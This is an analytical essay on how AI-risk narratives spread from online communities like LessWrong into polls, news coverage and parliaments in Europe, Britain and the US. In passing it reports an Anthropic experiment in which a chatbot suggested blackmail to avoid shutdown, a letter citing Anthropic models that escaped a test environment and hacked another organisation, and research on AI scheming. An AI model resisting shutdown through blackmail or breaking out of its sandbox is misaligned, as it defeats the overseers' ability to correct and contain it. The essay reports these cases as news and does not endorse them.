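The 50-point gap on jobs comes from a question about how people do their jobs, not whether they will have one. An accountant could expect AI to improve accounting and also to halve the number of accountants. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, the gap was half as large. The public's most common expectation about AI, held by 64%, was that it would lead to fewer jobs, and 39% of experts agreed.

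Experts also misjudge how often the public interacts with AI. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed the results with podcast host Robert Wiblin. Nearly 80% of experts thought that people in the US interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they did. Some adults may underreport their use, since people don't always know when they are using AI. Still, experts who assume that people use AI several times a day will find it hard to understand why so many see no benefit in it.

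Scientists who work on AI may be more conflicted than the table suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard in which 40.9% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Sceptics made up 25.3% of the public, compared with 9.5% of the scientists.

A reporter who reads only LessWrong will therefore overestimate how much the public thinks about extinction, while one who talks only to speakers at AI conferences will underestimate how worried the public is about work and the economy. Averaging the two groups' views would not help, because neither says much about electricity bills or customer service.

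### Staff at AI companies

There is much less evidence about people who work for AI companies. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also slightly more likely than university researchers to worry most about jobs (9% compared with 7%) and about hype (7% to 4%). But these firms could be anything from a hospital supplier to OpenAI, so the survey is weak evidence about the few companies that build the most powerful systems.

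Staff at those companies do post on LessWrong, but not always freely. According to Transformer, in about 2022 companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind began restricting what employees could publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. This account covers only one company, but if it is typical, an employee's optimistic post is weak evidence that colleagues share that optimism, and we can't infer from employees' silence about a danger that they have dismissed it.

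### Whether insularity matters

Critics argue that a community this closed is a poor guide to what the public cares about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says most people are concerned about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, while the AI safety field talks mostly to itself. In March 2026 a protest in San Francisco against the race to build superintelligence drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Some insiders agree with the criticism. About two years earlier, a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, and "being too insular" was one of the main complaints. Wiblin said he and almost everyone he talks to about AI are "completely out of touch" with how the public feels.

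In Pew's open-ended answers, people often feared what AI does to minds and relationships. One teacher worried that AI was taking over children's curiosity, creativity and ability to solve problems. Wiblin, who uses AI for hours a day and finds it mentally stimulating, said the worry made sense to him only when he imagined his own child never having to do a task alone. He shared such concerns but would not have ranked them first, and he thought few people in the AI industry would.

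LessWrong is mostly male, and American men are less worried about AI than women, so demographics do not explain this difference in priorities. LessWrong has so much writing about catastrophe because of what attracts people to the site. In the 2024 survey, 22% of respondents had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Weighting by age and sex would not correct for this self-selection.

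Defenders of the forums can answer that their arguments should be judged on merit, not on how well their members represent the public. Most people would want to hear structural engineers' concerns about a bridge before driving over it, even though engineers are not a representative sample of the public. If a LessWrong author argues that a training method will teach AI systems to deceive their developers, the author's age, sex or taste in fiction does not affect whether the argument is sound. Transformer is critical of the community, but says LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, good-faith discussions at a speed that traditional academic venues rarely match. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI.

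The comparison with engineers has limits. People trust structural engineers partly because millions of bridges have stayed up. The central arguments on LessWrong concern systems more powerful than any that exist, so outsiders have less of a track record to check and depend more on independent criticism, which a closed community gets less of. David Krueger, an AI professor who has posted on LessWrong, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

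Transformer reports that researchers in language processing complain about newcomers from the safety community rediscovering existing methods. It also cites another group of researchers, who warn that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who taught sign language to apes 50 years ago and saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. This group wants stricter evidence because it takes scheming seriously. Shared funding may narrow the range of ideas further. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from fairly close to the community.

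Critics are right that specialist forums don't represent public opinion. Good arguments don't answer that criticism, because even a brilliant essay on superintelligence isn't evidence of what the public worries about. Insularity is a reason to have outsiders review the forums' arguments about AI, but not to dismiss those arguments unread. It also makes agreement within a forum less impressive, since twenty members convinced by the same essay are much weaker evidence than twenty separate investigations that reached the same result.

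### Agreeing to slow down for different reasons

Specialists and the public seem closest on the pace of AI development. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers seemed to support pausing or slowing it. About the same share of Americans tell pollsters that AI is advancing too quickly, though thinking this is not the same as supporting a pause.

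The reasons also differ. Alignment researchers typically want more time because nobody yet knows how to keep a much more capable system under control. Pollsters didn't ask people to explain their answers about pace, but responses to other questions suggest that many are thinking of jobs, children and the erosion of human skills. The two groups' concerns do overlap to some extent. Pew found that fear of losing control was among the public's main concerns, and a notable share of people mentioned the films *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when they described AI's risks in their own words.

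People who agree on slowing AI down may therefore disagree about specific rules. A law that paused the training of the most powerful new models but left existing chatbots alone could satisfy a LessWrong author but do nothing for a parent whose son uses a chatbot to do his homework. That parent might welcome a ban on chatbots in schools, which the LessWrong author would consider almost irrelevant to human survival.

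Campaigners disagree about whether such an alliance can last. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement would probably drop existential risk in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds, such as stopping data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks the two sides have more in common, because both object to a few executives and investors gaining enormous unchecked power. That shared objection could unite people against the companies, but many alignment researchers would still fear a superintelligence built by a well-run public laboratory.

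## How ideas about AI risk move from online communities into the news

Most people never visit LessWrong, so its ideas reach them, if at all, through others, such as newspaper columnists, writers of popular books and YouTube presenters. These people choose which ideas to pass on and sometimes change their meaning.

### Writers, books and famous supporters

According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the usual response to concern about AI risk in about 2007 was to come back when anyone believed it "besides random Internet crackpots". Then Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk publicly expressed concern, and sceptics began to ask why AI researchers weren't concerned too. A warning from someone as famous as Hawking was newsworthy even if forum members had been giving the same warning for years.

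Books also helped these ideas reach the news, since a journalist can review a book or interview its author much more easily than summarise ten years of forum threads. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than people, and Musk promoted it on Twitter. The New Yorker's November 2015 profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, credited Bostrom with applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academic thought, but did not present the book as deeply original.

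Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, eventually became a public figure too. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a *New York Times* profile from September 2025, begins with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, published on LessWrong, someone asks Metz, a *New York Times* reporter, why Yudkowsky had more influence than the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The suggested answer is that Yudkowsky's ideas seemed credible to people in Silicon Valley who already spoke the language of science and technology. If this insider's guess is right, technology reporters may have first heard the ideas from engineers and executives they were already interviewing.

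Some writers have used stories instead of arguments to convey AI risk. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. Soon afterwards the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on the podcast "Interesting Times". Douthat said the scenario had given him about two hours of dark thoughts, after which he had to think about tariffs, the new pope and his children. He is only one reader, but his reaction fits the polls, which found that many people are concerned about AI but that it is not foremost in their minds.

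### Open letters

In March 2023 several prominent pieces about existential risk appeared within three weeks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) mentions *New York Times* articles by the columnist Ezra Klein on March 12 and the historian Yuval Noah Harari on March 24, and a *Time* article by Yudkowsky on March 29 calling for a shutdown of AI development. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

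An open letter is easy to report because it has a date, a demand and a list of well-known names, but readers can't tell from a signature why someone signed. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes that many who signed the March 2023 letter did not believe AI posed an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. Counting every signatory as worried about extinction would therefore overstate how many were. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 was harder to misread in this way because it mentioned extinction.

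### How "p(doom)" reached the newspapers

"P(doom)" means the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a LessWrong comment on May 25, 2009. For the next 14 years, it was mainly shorthand among LessWrong users and AI researchers. On July 12, 2023, the business magazine *Fast Company* explained to readers how to calculate their own score. Australia's ABC News published an article about the term two days later, and *The New York Times* published one on December 6.

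*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a January 2024 post by Isaac King, argues that the term "p(doom)" harms discussion of existential risk because people use it for different probabilities. Some mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, others the chance within two centuries, and others the chance if someone builds superintelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century and a 50% chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. The researcher's p(doom) is 50% if someone builds superintelligence, but 20% (0.4 × 0.5) overall. A newspaper could correctly report either number, but few readers would know which probability it was.

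On April 27, 2023, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, published separate estimates for several bad outcomes. He put the chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction from building it at about 20%. Six days later, *The Independent* ran a headline saying that the "ChatGPT creator" saw a 50% chance of AI ending in "doom". Readers who took "doom" to mean extinction would have thought his estimate of that risk was more than twice as high as it was.

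By 2025 the term had also entered academic writing, where its meaning changed again. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) uses it for the median estimate of 5% from a survey of machine learning researchers. The term had referred to one person's guess, and using it for a survey result makes it sound more like a measurement.

### Paying for an audience

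Campaign groups also pay popular video creators to cover AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, describes the sponsorships of ControlAI, a British campaign group. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science series *SciShow* received 1.8 million. In the visible-share formula, sponsorship greatly increases *m*, the number of views per post.

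A video's view count doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. Hank Green, who made the sponsored *SciShow* episode, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took a range of opinions seriously.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship required creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs. Sponsorship may therefore move discussion of AI closer to the public's main concerns, even when the sponsor is mainly worried about extinction.

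Creators also choose words that attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

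The AI industry pays for its message too. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. These groups call AI safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of impeding American progress. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the super PACs as "deep-pocketed" but gives no totals, so it doesn't show which side spends more. A fair comparison would also have to separate spending on elections from spending on videos.

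### What AI news contains

The amount of news coverage matters because media influence which issues people and politicians consider important, an effect called agenda setting. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research in which issues that got more coverage in traditional news media tended to become more important to the public over time.

Existential risk makes up a fairly small part of AI news. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using the language model GPT-4o, they found 16,312 articles that described at least one negative effect of AI, and sorted the effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

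| Type of risk | Share of these articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as loss of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These percentages cover only articles that mentioned a harm. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers collected.

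The figures are approximate. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so they probably missed many pieces in papers such as *The New York Times*. They also compared GPT-4o's classifications of 1,060 effects with people's and found that about 15% were in a clearly wrong category. Counting articles also gives a passing mention the same weight as *Time*'s cover of June 12, 2023, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", so existential risk could be memorable even if it is rare in the news.

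The low figure for environmental risks is surprising, given how many Americans now oppose data centres near their homes. The sample of articles ends in October 2024 and includes only national outlets, so it would miss later coverage and local papers' stories about electricity bills.

### How coverage differs by politics and country

Right-leaning outlets in the global sample mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets, but mentioned environmental risks in 0.7%, compared with 2.4%.

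In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at national and political differences, analysing 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but 25.1% of Israeli ones, so a reader's impression of AI's main dangers may depend on where they live.

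In the United States, left- and right-leaning outlets often covered the same type of risk but gave different accounts of what AI was doing, who was responsible and what should follow. For example, 36.2% of left-leaning articles and 43.1% of right-leaning ones covered people misusing AI. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-leaning outlets warned that AI would spread far-right content. The right-leaning group contained only about 460 articles, so its percentages are less certain than those for the whole country.

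This study counted existential risk under "AI safety, failures and limitations", a category that appeared in 20.0% of US articles. Left-leaning outlets in that category wrote mostly about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with safeguards that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. The 20.0% is therefore not the share of news about existential risk, because it includes many stories about faulty chatbots.

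Existential risk seems to get more attention in opinion pages than in news pages, though it is still a minority subject. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, published up to October 2023. They classified 11 as mainly about long-term risk (including existential risk), 31 as mainly about short-term risk, and 32 as not mainly about risk.

A few academics wrote most of the Swedish pieces on long-term risk. Academics alone wrote eight of the 11, and academics wrote two more with people in industry. None came from politicians, campaign groups or computer scientists. One mathematician wrote four. An editor can publish such a piece because its argument is interesting, but readers who see four in a year or two may not notice that one person wrote them all.

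### Whether coverage changes readers' minds

News about existential risk makes people more worried about it, at least for a short time. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, showed a different news article or video about it to each of seven groups of 50 Americans. Participants' average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, with the largest rise after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. The study had no comparison group. Participants also answered the same questions before and after a warning about AI, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

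The answers people gave before seeing any news may better reflect the effect of ordinary coverage. When asked to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, 12.3% of participants mentioned AI, up from 6.9% in a similar study in December 2022. ChatGPT was released and covered in the news around this time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using the chatbot from the effect of reading about it.

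Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after the event.

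The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoints, so the median had to jump from one midpoint to another. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

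The talk mostly influenced newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them, though ten people are too few to establish a pattern. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the true effect was smaller than the measured one.

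The audience's views were also unusual before the talk began. Of the 89 people, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. A reporter who judged opinion by this audience would have overestimated agreement among US voters and probably among Harvard students. Soares also both gave the talk and helped write the study, but the more serious problem is that people who choose to attend a talk about extinction may respond to it differently from people who come across the subject in the news.

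### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published in 2024, *The Washington Post* ran a similarly dismissive article a week later. Newspapers therefore spread criticism of warnings about existential risk as well as the warnings themselves.

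Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were American except 1,500 British people in the second experiment. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject rather than style.

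Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read about existential risk and the control group. Distraction would appear as negative numbers in the last three rows.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
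|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of that many tests (69 × 0.05) would appear significant by chance even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The two increases in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained significant.

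Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people dismiss other risks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because participants read the headlines once and rated the risks in a survey. Rating two problems as serious is also easier than deciding which one deserves time or money.

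Hoes and Gilardi's claim about whether existential risk narratives distract people became stronger as it spread. In their detailed results, they report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Their title says the narratives "do not distract", and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the study, says the distraction claim "simply is not true".

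Many critics worry more about talk of extinction distracting governments and companies than about it distracting newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether regulators' attention and research funding are diverted. Front-page space and parliamentary time are limited, so extinction could displace other subjects there even if readers can worry about both.

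Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this institutional version of the argument. It holds that talk of existential risk:

- increases hype and investment in AI
- lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation
- helps companies focus public debate on the future
- leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future AI

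These effects would then draw attention away from present harms.

The researchers ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the increased worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer, but the reasoning is sound on this point. It shows that critics haven't proved their case, though distraction may still happen.

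If extinction displaces other subjects in newspapers, articles about bias and privacy should become rarer as articles about extinction become more common. In the Swedish opinion pieces, those on short-term risk instead increased more than those on long-term risk after ChatGPT's release. That is a small sample from one country, but the same test would work on the thousands of dated articles in the global study.

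### Whether a funded network manufactured the alarm

Weiss-Blatt argues that a well-funded campaign largely produced the alarm about AI in 2023. By her count, organisations linked to effective altruism had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. She writes that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funding for the Future of Life Institute, and that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement. In her account, the two groups' letters received extensive coverage, newspapers filled their opinion pages with predictions of doom, and politicians then took up the claims.

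Weiss-Blatt is right that much of the publicity was organised. When hundreds of experts sign a letter, readers may assume that they spoke up independently, even when a campaign group wrote the text and collected the signatures. Reporters should say who organised such a letter and who funded the work.

However, much of the half a billion dollars paid for research and for building the field rather than for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the recent effort to reach the public through videos as a change from a decade spent trying to persuade elite institutions. The ideas are also older than the funding Weiss-Blatt counts, since Tyler's comment about p(doom) dates from 2009.

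Weiss-Blatt's own account attributes some of the media coverage to events that no donor paid for. She describes a February 2023 *New York Times* article about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a turning point, after which news outlets competed to publish more outlandish claims. Her statement that existential risk "took over" media coverage also doesn't fit the global study, where existential risk appeared in about 7% of articles that mentioned a harm.

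The strongest objection is that funding can explain why many people hear a claim but not whether it is true. Smoking would still cause cancer even if a health charity paid for every advertisement about smoking that a person saw. But funding matters when people treat the number of worried experts as evidence, because donors may mostly support researchers who already take the risk of extinction seriously.

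David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI, and has recently launched his own AI super PAC. Funding for either the industry or its critics can't settle whether AI is dangerous. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks money for the opposing camps has polarised the field. She says policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

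## How online narratives reach lawmakers

Lawmakers can adopt an idea from an online community without misjudging what voters think. A senator might quote a LessWrong essay, for example, because its argument seems sound. If the senator quotes it because "everyone is terrified of this", they may also have misread public opinion. The record of how ideas about human extinction entered speeches and bills is fairly clear, but there is much less research on what lawmakers think voters believe about AI.

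### From a one-sentence statement to the European Parliament

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress.

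LessWrong users had been making the same claim for over a decade, but few legislators had reason to read the site. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an EA Forum post from the day of publication, expressed hope that the statement would bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can voice in mainstream politics without seeming extreme.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* reached the European Parliament within four months of its publication. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, read it in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on September 13. The official text of her speech matches the statement word for word.

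Von der Leyen attributed the warning to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and did not suggest that European voters shared it, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the statement an affirmation of "growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. She adopted the narrative, but nothing in the speech indicates that she mistook it for public opinion.

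Her proposals had little to do with extinction. She urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as soon as possible. She also suggested an international scientific panel like the one on climate change and offered start-ups time on European supercomputers. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the statement cannot have prompted it, though it may have made the scientific panel easier to argue for.

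Kayser-Bril (2026), of the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, reads the speech very differently in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, arguing that AI companies use talk of extinction as a deliberate distraction. As evidence, the article says that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules "a few seconds" after quoting the statement. In the official text, more than 350 words, or two to three minutes of speaking, separate the two passages, and her call for binding law comes between them. Kayser-Bril's point about vocabulary is better supported, since the article finds no mention of societal collapse among AI's risks in a Commission document from 2021. But von der Leyen also asked for faster adoption of a law that covers present harms, which she would be unlikely to do if the industry had distracted her from them.

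### How the wording reached British politicians

ControlAI, the campaign group that sponsors YouTube videos about AI risk, has presented part of the 2023 sentence to hundreds of politicians. Its *Campaign Statement* opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it asks the British government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

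*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 politicians had signed by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of the 650 members of the House of Commons had signed. The post's two authors disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and many of their figures come from ControlAI.

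A signature is also a weaker commitment than it may seem. The sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, so a politician with no opinion on extinction can honestly sign. Signatories commit themselves only to the parts about security and regulation.

Few of these politicians signed as a direct result of online debate. About three ControlAI staff held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and roughly half of those who were not already supporters signed afterwards. British subscribers to the group's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures. The campaign therefore depended on persuading politicians in person that the danger was real, which can work whether or not they think their voters are worried.

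Organised email could still mislead a politician about voters. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts more than 160,000 messages about superintelligence to American and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, or about five each, partly because Americans have two senators and a representative. If 30,000 people were spread evenly over the 435 congressional districts and 650 British constituencies, there would be about 28 per seat. An aide who sees several messages a week may conclude that the district is alarmed, even though the writers are a tiny, self-selected part of it.

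### What members of parliament bring up themselves

Iqbal Mohamed opened a House of Commons debate on AI safety by thanking two people from the campaign group PauseAI for their help in preparing it (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025). He quoted the 2023 statement and warnings from Hinton and Bengio. Another member mentioned that people from ControlAI were watching from the gallery.

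Other members broadened the subject. Jim Shannon admitted he knew very little about AI, but described elderly constituents who come to his office to ask whether a message is a scam. Neil Duncan-Jordan wanted a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI, and Luke Charters talked about children who turn to chatbots for help with their mental health. Anneliese Dodds, who has signed ControlAI's statement, spent much of her time on hateful AI-generated videos and fake nude images.

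Dodds said the public wanted regulation, citing a survey in which 72% of people said they would be more comfortable with AI if it was properly regulated. Ayoub Khan warned that networks of bots can create "the illusion of public consensus when there is none". At least some politicians, then, know that a prominent message may not reflect what most people think. But one debate is a small sample, and members who attend a debate on AI safety probably know more about the subject than their colleagues.

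Talk of superintelligence has so far had little effect on British law. ControlAI drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, but bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In January 2026, the government told the House of Lords that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

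### Members of the US Congress

In *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong user describes using one AI model to collect every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and about a third of those were mainly worried about losing a technological race with China. The author calls the scores noisy, and they may be out of date, but they suggest that a politician can accept the forums' view of how powerful AI will become but not their view of the danger.

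Lawmakers who talk about extinction tend to credit experts, as von der Leyen did. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat from Florida, said that people who helped create the technology call it an existential threat and that "we might want to listen". At a House hearing described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, took the same point from a witness's testimony, and neither remark was a claim about what voters think.

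Congress's interest in AI risk may also stem from events rather than online narratives. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links lawmakers' growing concern about loss of control to recent cyber incidents. In a letter asking the Speaker of the House for hearings, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar cites three cases in which Anthropic's models left a test environment and hacked another organisation. Forum users had predicted such incidents, and their writing may have shaped how Casar's office understood them, but the incidents could also alarm a legislator who had never read a forum. The two influences are just as hard to separate in the case of Senator Bernie Sanders. Common Dreams reports that he cited the resignation post of September 2026 in support of a ban on superintelligence, but he had announced the proposed ban days earlier,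 according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Jobs in 33 parliaments

The largest study of what lawmakers say about AI covers its effects on work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 candidates, and a language model picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model agreed with a human reader on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

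Job displacement and income insecurity made up 53.1% of the threats in these speeches. The rest concerned control over workers (19.5%), falling behind other economies (14.8%) and skills gaps (12.5%). This fits the polls well, since job loss is also the harm most Americans expect from AI.

The study can't show that parliaments care about jobs and not extinction, because it counted only threats to work. A speech warning that AI could kill everyone would enter the sample only if it also discussed employment, and even then the warning would not count. Most talk of extinction is presumably among the roughly 14,000 candidate speeches that the model set aside, along with speeches on every other AI topic and some that weren't about AI at all.

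Speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of them about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Work accounts for around 60% of the growth in AI speeches. AI speeches that were not about work grew from about 0.87% to 1.13% of all speeches, so even if every one of them had been about extinction, the subject would have taken up about one speech in ninety in early 2026.

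Research on parliamentary speech about AI risk in general is scarce. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes an exploratory project on all kinds of AI debate in the British Parliament, but it covers only 2015 to 2022, before the extinction statement. Chueri and Törnberg plan to release their data. Researchers could then check whether words such as "extinction" and "superintelligence" became more common after May 30, 2023, in the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg set aside.

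Local officials seem to have had other worries. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*, based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, found that local policymakers expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Many felt poorly informed about AI, which gives whoever briefs them first a chance to shape their views.

### How congressional staff misjudge voters

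Members of Congress learn much of what they know about their voters from their staff. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed senior staff and found that these staff systematically misjudged constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. Staff also tended to project their own views onto voters.

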